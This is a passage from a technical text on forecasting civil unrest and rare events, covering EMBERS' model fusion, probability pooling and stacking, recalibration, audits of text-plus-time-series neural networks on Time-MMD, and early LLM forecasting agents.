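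Iacus and colleagues found that recent violence in the same place and nearby mattered most for forecasts a few months ahead, and that slow-changing inputs such as population or infant mortality added little. The finding is plausible, but their design made that result likely. Infant mortality differs greatly between countries but barely changes from month to month within one, so a model trained on a single country has almost no variation in it to learn from.

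## Combining separate forecasts from each source

Late fusion combines only the finished forecasts, so the separate models can use different methods and cover different places, whereas early fusion requires every source in one table. EMBERS mainly used late fusion.

### EMBERS' five models and fusion engine

EMBERS ran five models side by side. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported their average quality, out of 4, over one month:

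| Model | Sources | What produced an alert | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook | A call to protest with a future date | 2.76 |
| Volume-based | News, blogs, tweets, exchange rates, Tor use, ICEWS, GDELT | A high probability from the regression | 2.88 |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets | Clusters of tweets containing newly distinctive words | 2.97 |
| Cascades | Tweets | A topic that spread from user to user | 3.0 |
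| Baseline | MITRE's list of past protests | A combination of place, cause, group and weekday that had recently recurred | 3.0 |

The cascades model used chains of tweets as signs of recruitment. Each chain began with one user's tweet and added any follower who tweeted on the same topic soon afterwards, then any of that person's followers who did the same, and so on. A regression used the size and duration of these chains to forecast protests on the topic for the next day. In the month of the comparison, this model issued alerts only in Argentina and Venezuela. The baseline model forecast two weeks ahead, but about two thirds of its combinations occurred only once in three months, so it couldn't forecast them.

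The developers tuned each model for precision and relied on the five together for recall, according to Muthiah and colleagues. A fusion engine then turned the models' alerts into one list:

1. It removed duplicates. If two alerts had the same place, cause, group and date, it discarded the later one. If only the dates differed, by two days at most, it updated the earlier alert.
2. It filled in missing details. Some models couldn't name a city or a group, so the engine chose a likely one from MITRE's past records.
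3. It moved improbable alerts to a more likely city nearby.
4. It suppressed weak alerts, using a random forest to predict each one's quality.

Suppression raised the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2. Filling in details also raises the score but adds little information. If labour groups held 60% of a city's past wage protests, writing "labour" in every blank earns 0.6 points on average without any evidence about the next protest. When two models produce the same alert in different ways, their agreement is a reason to raise its probability, but the rule on duplicates wastes that information by dropping one copy.

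The combined list had an average quality score of 3.11, higher than any of the five models alone. But in five of the ten countries, at least one model scored higher than the combined list. In Colombia, for example, the baseline model scored 3.15 and the combined list scored 2.86. Combining the models mainly improved recall, which reached 0.82, because each model covered only some of the protests.

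IARPA set targets for the end of each year of the programme:

| Measure | Month 12: target / result | Month 24: target / result | Month 36: target / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Probability score | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Quality score | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
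| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |

EMBERS missed the quality target every time, although the gap shrank from 0.43 to 0.10 points while the target rose. It also narrowly missed the last recall target. Muthiah and colleagues found lead time the easiest target, because organisers often announce protests weeks ahead. Quality was the hardest, because it adds up scores for four details and an improvement in one raises the total only slightly.

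Comparing EMBERS with a simple model based on recent protest rates gives a better idea of what the system added. In 2013, EMBERS had almost twice as many perfect matches as that model. For protests well above the recent norm, it scored nearly 0.5 points higher on quality in months of major unrest, such as June 2013. The two were about equal in quieter months, such as November, so the extra sources made little difference for routine protests.

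### Pooling probabilities

Tuke and colleagues criticise EMBERS' component models for reducing their forecasts to yes or no. A model that gives a protest a 51% chance and one that gives it 95% both produce an alert, and the combined system treats the two alerts the same. Combining the probabilities is better.

The simplest method is a weighted average, called a linear pool:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, with weights that add up to 1

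An average can't be higher than the highest forecast in it. In Marenga, the news alone gives 0.33 and the posts alone give 0.25. Their average is 0.29, so adding a second warning lowers the forecast, when it should stay at 0.33 or rise.

The alternative is to add up the evidence. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so the team first takes it out:

log odds = log base odds + Σ *wᵢ*(log oddsᵢ − log base odds)

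The term in brackets is the logarithm of source *i*'s likelihood ratio, the factor by which the source multiplies the base odds. The weights don't have to add up to 1. If all the sources are equally informative, the sum of the weights is the number of independent sources that would provide the same amount of evidence.

Suppose armed clashes occur in a district in 20% of weeks, and separate models for a newspaper, a radio station and public social media posts each give a probability of 0.6 for next week. Each forecast raises the odds from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 1.5 (0.6/0.4), a likelihood ratio of 6.

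| Relation between the sources | Total weight | Combined odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0.25 × 6³ = 54 | 0.98 |
| As much information as one and a half independent sources | 1.5 | 0.25 × 6^1.5 = 3.67 | 0.79 |
| All three repeat one wire report | 1 | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 0.60 |

The three forecasts are identical in every row, so the forecasts alone can't show which row is right. Treating repeated information as new is called double counting, and here it turns a moderate warning into near certainty. Even when the sources are independent, multiplying the three odds of 1.5 without first taking out the base rate counts it more than once and gives odds of 3.4, or a probability of 0.77.

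Partial overlap has a convenient formula in one special case. Suppose each source gives a normally distributed signal, with the same amount of noise before clashes as before quiet weeks, and the noise in any two sources has a correlation of ρ. With *n* equally good sources, each one's weight should be:

*w* = 1/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For three sources with a correlation of 0.5, each weight is 0.5 and the total is 1.5, as in the middle row. Adding more sources of the same kind soon stops helping, because the total cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty sources that all give 0.6 count for less than two independent ones, and the combined probability stays below 0.90.

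### Learning the weights by stacking

Stacking estimates the weights from past forecasts:

1. Train each source's model on the early part of the record and have it forecast the next few months. Then add those months to the training data and repeat.
2. Put the forecasts in a table, with one column per model and one row per week, beside what happened.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the evidence in each column. Its coefficients are the weights.

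The forecasts used for stacking must come from weeks the models weren't trained on. A model with 800 keywords can fit its training weeks almost perfectly, so stacking on those weeks would give it far too much weight.

In the example above, suppose all three models gave 0.6 in 100 weeks, and clashes followed in 79 of them. The odds are 79/21, or 3.76, which is 15 times the base odds. The total weight is therefore log 15/log 6, or 1.5. Even with 100 weeks, the 95% range for the total is about 1.2 to 1.8.

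The same record could also arise if the three sources repeat one wire report in half of those weeks and are independent in the other half. The right forecasts would then be 0.60 for the first kind of week and 0.98 for the second, which also average 0.79. Stacking would be right on average, but too high in the first kind of week and too low in the second. A team that checks where each story came from, as the Marenga team did when it reduced 40 articles to one account, can use separate weights for the two kinds of week.

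With few events, the weights are unstable. If two models nearly always agree, the regression may give one a weight of 1.4 and the other −0.4. One remedy is to pull the weights towards equality until there is enough evidence to justify different weights. *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (2019) does this for a weighted average of flu forecasts, updating the weights every week using only the current season's data. The adaptive weights outperformed equal weights and roughly matched fixed weights that needed years of training data.

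A simple version treats equal weighting as 20 weeks of evidence. Suppose the data favour a weight of 0.8 for one of three models. After five weeks, the model's weight is (5 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.333)/25, or 0.43. After 60 weeks of similar results, it is 0.68. This approach suits a new outbreak or a new source. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* applies a related method to political forecasts, with weights that depend on how well each model did in a validation period.

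### Bayesian model fusion

*Bayesian Model Fusion for Forecasting Civil Unrest* (Hoegh, Leman and colleagues, 2015) replaced EMBERS' rule on duplicates with an estimate of how much agreement between models should count. It kept four of the five EMBERS models and replaced the fifth, cascades, with a "spatial scan" that looked for growing geographic clusters of protest tweets.

Their method first groups similar alerts, with at most one from each model. Five models can produce 31 kinds of group, from one model alone to all five together. For each kind, the method estimates the probability that a protest follows. It assumes that every model has a hidden score and issues an alert when the score is above zero. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, with one set of averages and correlations for groups that match a protest and another for those that don't. Bayes' rule converts these distributions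 into probabilities, so alerts from two models that usually issue them together raise the estimated probability less than alerts from two that seldom do.

With data from May 2013 for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the estimates included:

| Models in the group | Probability of a protest |
|---|---|
| Planned protest | 0.21 |
| Spatial scan | 0.24 |
| Planned protest and spatial scan | 0.51 |
| Keyword volume | 0.06 |
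| Dynamic query expansion | 0.53 |
| Dynamic query expansion and keyword volume | 0.59 |
| Past protests (the baseline model) | 0.75 |
| Past protests, planned protest and dynamic query expansion | 0.90 |

Planned protest and the spatial scan were weak alone but much stronger together. The keyword volume model added little to dynamic query expansion, possibly because both use tweets. Its figure alone is low partly because the other four models made no forecast in that case. Averaging the two models' separate figures, 0.53 and 0.06, would give about 0.30, half the method's estimate for the pair.

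The system issues an alert if its probability exceeds a threshold η:

η = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed event)

If a missed protest is four times as bad for a hospital as a false alarm, η is 0.2, and the planned-protest alert is sent on its own. If the two are equally bad for a coach company, η is 0.5, and the alert is sent only once the spatial scan also predicts the protest. The probabilities are approximate because suppressing one kind of group leaves protests that can match other alerts, which changes the other probabilities. An exact solution would require comparing 2³¹ (about two billion) sets of rules.

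In tests on June 2013, higher thresholds improved precision and quality but lowered recall, as expected. June was an unusual test month, though, because protests in Brazil rose from 74 in May to 425 in June, so almost any alert for Brazil had many events to match.

*Predictive Model Fusion* (Hoegh, 2016) tested a refined version on simulated data. Three of the five simulated models were right 70% of the time and tended to agree, while the other two were independent and right 80% of the time. If the three always agree, they decide every majority vote, so the vote is right 70% of the time. Counting them as one model that breaks ties between the other two raises this to 86%. With only 50 training examples, Hoegh's method gave better probabilities than the alternatives at every level of correlation. It also made the fewest yes-or-no errors when correlation was high, although a majority vote worked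 well when correlation was low.

Real protests were much harder to forecast. Hoegh fitted the method to six months of data for each of six capitals, then forecast whether a protest would occur on each day of the next three months. The third column below shows the error from always predicting the more common outcome.

| City | Days with a protest | Error of a constant guess | Error of the combined forecast |
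|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | 57% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Bogotá | 34% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| San Salvador | 40% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Mexico City | 71% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Montevideo | 39% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Caracas | 68% | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The constant guess did better in three cities and tied in one. The comparison is rough because the share of days with a protest covers all nine months, but it doesn't support Hoegh's conclusion that the system captured most of the relevant information. A good combination method can't make up for weak component forecasts, and this one used only yes-or-no forecasts.

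### Recalibration after pooling

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The average of several calibrated models' forecasts usually isn't calibrated. It stays too close to the base rate because each model lacks information that the others have. Multiplying evidence from overlapping sources makes the combined forecast too extreme.

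EMBERS alerts with higher probabilities matched protests more often, but that only shows that the probabilities were in the right order. If 70% of the alerts given a probability of 0.9 and 40% of those given 0.6 had matched, the order would have been right, but both probabilities would have been 0.2 too high.

The beta-transformed linear pool corrects an average by passing it through a curve:

*p*′ = B(*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …)

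B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. It rises from 0 to 1, and two parameters, α and β, determine its shape. If both are 1, B leaves the average unchanged.

| Average | α = 2, β = 2 | α = 2, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that a curve with equal parameters above 1 raises averages over 0.5 and lowers those under it. This is wrong for uncommon events. If the base rate is 0.2, an average of 0.30 is a mild warning, but this curve lowers it almost to the base rate. The curve with unequal parameters leaves 0.20 nearly unchanged and raises warnings such as 0.30.

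The team has to estimate the parameters from past forecasts, and a flexible curve can overfit a short record. *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (2022), which combined 27 flu models, notes that the best degree of flexibility varies with the application. Stacking by logistic regression already makes much of this correction, because its intercept and weights can adjust forecasts that are too high or too extreme, so a separate recalibration step matters most for plain averages. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out that the beta curve can also correct a single forecast before pooling.

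Combining forecasts of counts also requires choosing whether to average their probabilities or their quantiles (their medians, 95th percentiles and so on). Suppose one model predicts 80 clashes and another 120, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a standard deviation of 22. Averaging the quantiles gives a single peak at 100 and a standard deviation of 10. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes the quantile average as sharper and better at preserving a shape the forecasts share. But when two models disagree this much, a standard deviation of 10 probably understates the uncertainty.

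### Choosing between early and late fusion

*Forecasting a Moving Target* (Chakraborty, Khadivi and colleagues, 2014), part of the EMBERS project, compared late and early fusion by forecasting flu cases in 15 Latin American countries two weeks beyond the latest official figures. The forecasts used weather, news of outbreaks, tweets and Google searches. On a scale from 0 to 4, average accuracy was 2.95 for late fusion, 2.88 for early fusion and 2.75 for weather, the best single source. Late fusion was appreciably better in eight countries and early fusion in four. A difference this small is a poor reason to choose either method, and practical considerations matter more.

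Late fusion can keep working when a source fails, because the other models don't use its data, but the remaining weights have to change. With three sources and a correlation of 0.5, each source has a weight of 0.5. If two fail and the third gives a forecast of 0.60, leaving its weight at 0.5 lowers the combined forecast to 0.38. Its weight should rise to 1, which keeps the forecast at 0.60.

This protection also depends on models that don't use the failed source. Four of EMBERS' five models used tweets, so losing Twitter would have damaged all four. Shared software creates the same risk, since one faulty date rule can weaken every model that relies on it.

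Late fusion is also easier to audit. EMBERS stored every message and processing step, so an analyst could see which model had produced an alert and from which texts. It also generated a short summary of each alert. One summary, of a forecast that a protest would take place in Caracas on 18 February 2014, misdated a statement by the Venezuelan president to December 2014, ten months after the forecast. An analyst who noticed the error could check the original article. Tuke and colleagues recommend showing users how much of a forecast comes from the usual rate of protests and how much from new posts, because a warning for a traditional protest day means something different from one prompted by a sudden burst of messages.

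The main advantage of early fusion is that it can learn interactions between sources. Hoegh and colleagues give the example of Facebook and Twitter, which may reinforce each other in one country and reach different groups in another. A model that uses data from only one platform can't learn this. In Marenga, separate models for posts and diesel would miss most of the interaction between them. But one large model needs more events and is harder for several specialist teams to build and maintain.

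Hybrids such as EMBERS, with its volume-based regression among the five models, can keep some of both advantages. A team can also let the weight on one forecast depend on another source:

weight on the posts forecast = *w*₁ + *w*₂ × diesel

Here "diesel" is 1 when the price is up and 0 when it is steady. In the earlier Marenga regression, a tripling of posts added 0.4 to the log odds when diesel was steady and 1.8 when it was up, so the weight should be 4.5 times as large when diesel is up. Letting the weight vary with diesel adds only one parameter, which a team with 26 past strikes might just be able to estimate. If the diesel feed fails, the team can switch to a single weight fitted without diesel and leave the posts model unchanged.

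## Joining text to numerical series in neural networks

In the regression for Marenga, someone has to decide in advance that a reported strike vote matters and give it a column. A neural network can take in the whole article and learn from past outcomes which parts to use. Researchers have recently built many networks that combine text with numerical series, and they usually report better forecasts than with the numbers alone. But tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the text contributes almost nothing in some of these networks.

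### Turning a report into a vector

A network can only calculate with numbers, so it first has to convert each report into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length:

1. Split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. Run the tokens through a language model such as BERT or GPT-2, which gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it.
3. Pool the token vectors into one, usually by averaging them.
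4. Pass the result through a small trainable layer, the projection, which converts it to the length that the forecasting network needs.

Most designs freeze the language model and train only the projection and the forecasting network, which saves computing time. However, averaging the token vectors can obscure the important part of an article. If four of an article's 400 tokens report a strike vote, they make up only 1% of the average. Two articles about Marenga's buses, one with the vote and one without, can therefore end up with almost the same vector.

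### Channels, cross-attention and corrections

In the formulas below, *x* stands for the past values of the series, *e* for the text vector, *f* for the forecasting network and *ŷ* for its forecast.

One design adds the text as extra series, or channels:

*uₜ* = [*xₜ* ; *Weₜ*]

*ŷ* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u_L*)

The projection *W* turns each period's text into a few numbers, which the network places next to that period's numerical values. *TAC-Time* (Liang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses as many text channels as numerical ones. If the Marenga team tracked weekly strikes and diesel prices, the network would receive four series, two of them made from the articles. Because this early fusion combines text and numbers at the input, the network can learn that certain articles matter more when diesel prices are rising.

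Cross-attention keeps the pieces of text separate and lets the numerical history determine how much weight each piece gets:

*aⱼ* = exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*)

*c* = Σⱼ *aⱼvⱼ*

*ŷ* = *f*(*x*, *c*)

The network calculates the query *q* from the numbers, and a key *kⱼ* and a value *vⱼ* from each passage of text. The query and keys all have length *d*. Suppose three passages, about a strike vote, the weather and a football match, have scores (*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) of 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the summary *c* draws mostly on the passage about the vote. If all the scores were equal, each passage would get a third of the weight.

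A third design, a form of late fusion, adds a correction to the finished numerical forecast:

*ŷ* = *f*(*x*) + *w* × *g*(*e*)

Here *g* is a small network that turns the text vector into a correction, and *w* is the correction's weight. If the forecast from the numerical series alone is 10 clashes next week, and a report of troop movements produces a correction of 3 with *w* = 1, the final forecast is 13.

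### The Time-MMD benchmark

Researchers mostly compare these designs on Time-MMD, which Liu and colleagues released in 2024. It pairs numerical series with dated text in nine domains: agriculture, climate, economy, energy, environment, health, security, social good and traffic. *Does Text Actually Help?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists 297 monthly values for security and 11,102 daily values for environment. The forecasts run 6 to 12 months ahead for most of the monthly series and 48 to 336 days ahead for environment.

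The task is to forecast the level of a series, such as the unemployment rate, rather than whether an event will happen. Results on Time-MMD therefore apply to strikes and outbreaks only by analogy. The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE), which works like the Brier score but for quantities.

### Five substitutions for the text

Developers usually argue that text helps by showing that a network's error rises when they switch off its text branch. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, point out that this doesn't show whether the content of the text matters. They left the branch on and replaced the text, keeping every numerical input the same. They tested one network of each design: TaTS (text added as channels), Aurora (cross-attention) and MM-TSFLib (an added correction). The table shows the change in average error relative to the original text.

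| Text given to the network | TaTS | Aurora | MM-TSFLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | +0.02% | +0.05% |
| The same sentence for every date | 0.00% | +0.03% | +0.16% |
| Text from another date in the same domain | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.01% |
| Text from another domain | 0.00% | −0.01% | −0.03% |
| The true future values, written out | 0.00% | +0.02% | −0.14% |
| Text branch switched off | +7.5% | 0.00% | +1.9% |

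Sridhar and colleagues retrained TaTS and MM-TSFLib on each substitute, so both models had a chance to learn from the real text, but they did no better with it than with empty text. The result with the true future values is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT and GPT-2 split numbers into fragments that don't preserve their size. A network could therefore fail this test and still use a phrase such as "a sharp rise is expected".

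The last row seems to contradict the others for TaTS and MM-TSFLib. The explanation is a numerical column that comes with the Time-MMD data. It contains forecasts that a language model made from each series' own past values, and it behaves much like a moving average. Both networks blend this column, *p*, into their output:

TaTS: *ŷ* = (1 − *w*) × *f*(*x*, *e*) + *w* × *p*, with *w* = 0.5

MM-TSFLib: *ŷ* = (1 − *w*) × *f*(*x*) + *w* × (*g*(*e*) + *p*), with *w* = 0.1

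Suppose TaTS's network produces 10 whatever the text contains, the column holds 14, and *w* is 0.5. The forecast is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12. If the true value is 13, the squared error is 1. The switch that turns off the text also sets *w* to zero, which removes the column, so the forecast falls to 10 and the squared error rises to 9. A developer who compares the two errors would credit the text with an improvement that came entirely from the column.

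To separate the two effects, the researchers set the column to zero and left the text unchanged. MM-TSFLib's error rose by 1.5%, close to the 1.9% from switching off both, and the difference could easily be due to chance. TaTS's error rose by 20%, but that overstates how much the column helps, because *w* was still 0.5. At that weight, a column of zeros turns the forecast of 12 into 5, which is far worse than using the network's 10 alone.

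The blend appears only in the released code for TaTS, not in the published description. The code also failed to train the text projection, which kept its random starting values. The researchers fixed this before running their tests, and the text still made no difference.

Aurora doesn't use the column, and switching off its text branch changed nothing. Its attention weights were almost equal across its ten text summaries for every kind of text, similar to the case of the three passages with equal scores.

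A weakness of the audit is that it averages errors over nine domains with very different scales. Aurora's error is 72.7 in the security domain and no more than 1.6 in any other, so security makes up about 94% of the average. A 10% change in the health domain would move the average by 0.2%. The results for single domains support the finding for TaTS, whose error never changed by much more than 1%. MM-TSFLib's error in the economy domain sometimes changed by over 10%, but not in a way that suggests it used the text's content. With one of the eight forecasting networks tested, text from the wrong domain lowered the error by 13%.

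### Text collapse and training on the residual

Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining the vectors inside MM-TSFLib and TaTS. They measured the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the text branch's output varies:

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is direction *i*'s share of the total spread. If the output varies equally in two directions, the effective rank is 2. If one direction has 99% of the spread and the other has 1%, the effective rank is 1.06. Both networks had very low effective ranks with all six forecasting networks tested, which means that different texts produced nearly the same output, a problem the researchers call "text collapse".

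Text may contribute little because of how the networks learn. Most series resemble their own recent past, so the numerical part of a network quickly removes most of the error and leaves little for the text branch to improve. In one test on the environment domain, the training signal to MM-TSFLib's text branch fell within 500 steps to about a hundredth of the signal to the numerical part and never recovered.

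Their remedy, called REST-TS, trains the text branch on what the numbers fail to predict:

1. Keep a slow copy of the numerical network. After every training step, it retains 99% of its old weights and takes 1% from the current network.
2. Have this copy forecast from the numbers alone, and subtract its forecast from the true values. The difference is the residual.
3. Split the residual into a smooth trend, high-frequency noise and a remainder that the researchers call the event component.
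4. Train the text branch to predict the trend and the event component, while also training the whole network on the ordinary forecast.

If the forecast from the numbers alone is 10 and the true value is 18, the text branch has to account for the remaining 8. The numerical part can't account for it, because the gap excludes what the numbers could predict. The copy changes slowly so that the gap doesn't shrink too fast as the network memorises its training data. After training, the network discards the separate residual predictions and makes a single forecast from the combined text and numerical vectors.

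With four forecasting networks and nine domains, REST-TS had a lower error than the numbers alone in 35 of 36 cases. Its lead over TaTS depended heavily on the network:

| Forecasting network | Median reduction in error against TaTS | Worst domain | Best domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 10.0% | 0.7% | 45.4% |
| TimeBridge | 14.1% | −9.4% | 21.0% |
| iTransformer | 4.4% | −2.4% | 9.1% |
| PatchTST | 1.6% | −3.4% | 9.4% |

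These gains don't establish how much the text contributed. Removing the slow copy and the splitting of the residual raised the average error by only about 1%, and all the versions in that comparison kept the text and the residual training. In another test, removing the text changed REST-TS's forecasts more than its rivals' forecasts. This shows that the text affects the forecasts, but not that it makes them more accurate.

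### Weak texts or poor training

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the data don't cause text collapse, because it occurs in all nine domains and Time-MMD's reports are high quality. The first reason is weak, since a fault in how the benchmark was built would affect every domain. According to Sridhar and colleagues, Time-MMD's creators ran a web search for each date and joined several of the results. The texts also share a long standard opening, which makes their vectors more alike.

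The audit measured how alike the text vectors are using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction. The average similarity between the vectors for one date's text and the next date's was 0.992 with GPT-2 and 0.969 with BERT. REST-TS also uses a frozen GPT-2, so it starts from the same nearly identical vectors.

Highly similar vectors can still contain useful information. The vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. A projection can learn to magnify such a small difference if training encourages this, as residual training does. The effective rank of REST-TS's text branch averaged 1.9 with PatchTST and 2.1 with iTransformer. That is better than complete collapse, but two directions are very few for a collection of news and reports. The most likely explanation is that the encoded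 texts contain a faint signal that ordinary training doesn't use, which would make both sides partly right. Training REST-TS on shuffled texts would help test this, because any remaining advantage could not come from the texts' content.

*Unlocking the Value of Text* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Time-MMD's economy series was stored in reverse time order, so a network that used the file as supplied was predicting earlier values from later ones. After the order was corrected, PatchTST's error on the numbers alone was 0.210. Nguyen and colleagues report 0.017 for the same network, which suggests that they used the reversed series. Their largest gain over TaTS, 45.4%, was in the economy domain, so that figure is best left out of any assessment.

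### When text helped in 14 tasks

*Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts with and without text on 14 datasets, eight of them from *Time-MMD*, and found that text often didn't help. Models that used only numbers had the lowest squared error on six datasets and the lowest absolute error on seven. Adding text to Chronos, a forecasting model already trained on many other series, changed its average squared error from 0.466 to 0.471, a difference easily explained by chance.

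The study found that text was more likely to help when the text model was capable, the numerical model was fairly weak, the method of joining the two was suitable, training data was plentiful, and the text contained information missing from the numbers. The text model's capability mattered mainly when a language model made the forecast itself from a prompt. In networks that join vectors, larger text models were only slightly better, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than the much smaller BERT.

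The condition about new information has the clearest evidence, because Zhang and colleagues tested it on artificial series. In one set, the series changed exactly where the forecast began, so the change was evident only from the text. In the other, the change had already begun in the numerical history, and the text repeated it. The figures are squared errors.

| What changed | Only the text revealed it: numbers alone / with text | The numbers already showed it: numbers alone / with text |
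|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 / 0.477 | 0.449 / 0.428 |
| Seasonal pattern | 0.299 / 0.008 | 0.004 / 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.851 / 3.267 | 5.798 / 5.714 |

Text that repeated the numbers was almost useless. Text with new information cut the error by 97% for seasonal patterns and 41% for trends, but by only 15% for spikes, which most resemble rare events. Recognising a trend or cycle improves every later step of the forecast, while a spike affects only a few steps and the network has to get its timing and size right.

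The researchers also gave networks artificial texts about the future of real series, ranging from the exact change at the next step to a vague account of events that might cause it. Errors grew as the texts became less explicit and were highest when the text described only the past.

The results favour adding text as a correction after the main network. With Chronos, this gave an average squared error of 0.364 across five datasets. Adding text before the network gave 0.413, almost the same as the 0.412 for numbers alone. Text reportedly improved forecasts on all five datasets, so the comparison helps in choosing a design when text is useful, but it doesn't show whether text will be useful.

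### Two newer methods

VoT, a system built by Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to summarise reports and turn them into a numerical forecast, rather than relying on a pooled vector of the reports. The model draws on a similar past case in which it has already analysed its own mistake. VoT then combines this forecast with one from a numerical network, using separate weights for slow, medium and fast movements. In an example from the social good domain, the report-based forecast followed the slow movements better, while the network's forecast followed the fast ones better.

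VoT's squared error was 11% lower than PatchTST's in the energy domain and 15% lower in social good. Replacing random text with real reports lowered the error by 27.5% in energy, but this overstates the benefit of the reports because the random text made the forecasts worse. The 27.5% figure implies an error of about 0.31 with random text, compared with 0.25 for PatchTST, which used no text. Removing the branch that handles the reports is a fairer comparison. The researchers give two different figures for the error without that branch, which imply that the reports lowered the error in energy by either 4% or 9%. Some of that reduction could come from memory, since a language model's training data may include what happened after a report from 2020.

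TAC-Time, which adds text as channels, had lower errors than the numbers-only iTransformer in all nine domains, by 2% to 10% in eight of them. In the ninth, health, Liang and colleagues report an error of 1.4 for TAC-Time and 8.7 for iTransformer. Other studies put iTransformer's error in health at about 1.5 to 1.6, so the 8.7 is probably a mistake.

Training TAC-Time on shuffled text raised its error in agriculture from 0.370 to 0.371, which removed only a twentieth of its lead over iTransformer. In climate, the error rose from 0.324 to 0.340, which removed four fifths of the lead. The content of the text apparently mattered in climate, while the gain in agriculture came from other parts of the design, such as splitting each series into slow and fast components. Together with the results for VoT, this suggests that text in Time-MMD can improve forecasts by a few per cent in some domains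 if a network is built to use it.

### Choices for rare events

Text can help most in predicting rare events, because the numbers often contain no sign that one is coming. Marenga's weekly strike counts look much the same before a strike as before a quiet week. But most of the evidence above comes from series that change gradually, and a design that works for those can fail when there are only 26 strikes in 260 weeks.

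A correction is the safest way to add the text. For events, it should act on the log odds so that the forecast stays between 0 and 1:

log odds of a strike = log odds from the numbers + *g*(text)

If the numbers give a probability of 10%, the log odds are −2.20. A well-trained text branch should add 1.50 for an article that reports a strike vote. This is the logarithm of the vote's likelihood ratio of 4.5, and it raises the probability to 33%, as before. The branch should subtract 0.58 for an article that doesn't mention a vote, which lowers the probability to 6%. If the news feed fails, the team sets the correction to zero and the forecast returns to 10%.

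As in stacking, the team should train the text branch on numerical forecasts for weeks held out from the numerical model's training. Once a network has memorised the 26 strikes, its residuals contain nothing for the text branch to learn. REST-TS's slow copy delays this problem but doesn't remove it, because the copy learns from the same weeks.

Splitting the residual as REST-TS does is also risky for short events, because it discards the highest frequencies as noise and a one-step spike contains all frequencies equally. In a six-step forecast, the default settings would remove about half of the spike's height before the text branch could learn from it. A team that forecasts strikes would do better to skip the split and train on whether a strike occurred.

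The form of the text matters even more with so few events. A BERT vector has 768 numbers, about 30 for every strike in Marenga's record, so a network could easily find chance patterns. A better input would be a language model's answers to a few fixed questions about each article, such as whether the union has voted to strike, whether talks have broken down and whether a date is set. These answers are explicit, and they aren't diluted when the program averages a long article. With three or four columns of answers, an ordinary regression may do as well as a neural network.

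A network that learns from whole articles makes more sense if the team can pool records from many cities. Strike votes probably precede strikes in most of them, so a shared text branch could learn from thousands of events while each city keeps its own numerical model. The team would still need to test the network on cities excluded from training, because unions in some countries call votes mainly as a bargaining tactic, and the same article should change the forecast much less there.

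## Using language models to read the sources and forecast

A neural network needs many past strikes to learn which articles matter. A large language model has general knowledge of unions, ministries and strike votes from its training, so it can make a forecast even for a city with few records. To build a forecasting agent, developers give the model a search engine and sometimes access to databases. Given a question, the agent gathers evidence, weighs it and outputs a probability.

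### From a question to a probability

The agent starts by planning its searches. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed plans, in which the model writes three queries and reads the results, with adaptive ones, in which each query depends on earlier results. The test used ForecastBench, which has questions from prediction markets and from datasets such as ACLED. With the better of two search providers, the Brier score was 0.117 for fixed queries and 0.114 for adaptive ones, compared with 0.123 without search. With the other provider, the scores were 0.122 for fixed queries and 0.118 for adaptive ones, so the choice of provider mattered about as much as the plan. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a planner that splits a question into several angles and searches each one separately, so that the searches don't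 all find the same articles.

Models usually retrieve information one action at a time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent called BLF that takes up to ten steps. At each step it can search the web, summarise the results, open a page, fetch a data series or submit its forecast. It also keeps a short record of its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. This record made forecasts more accurate with two Gemini models but not with GPT-5.4, and Murphy doesn't know why.

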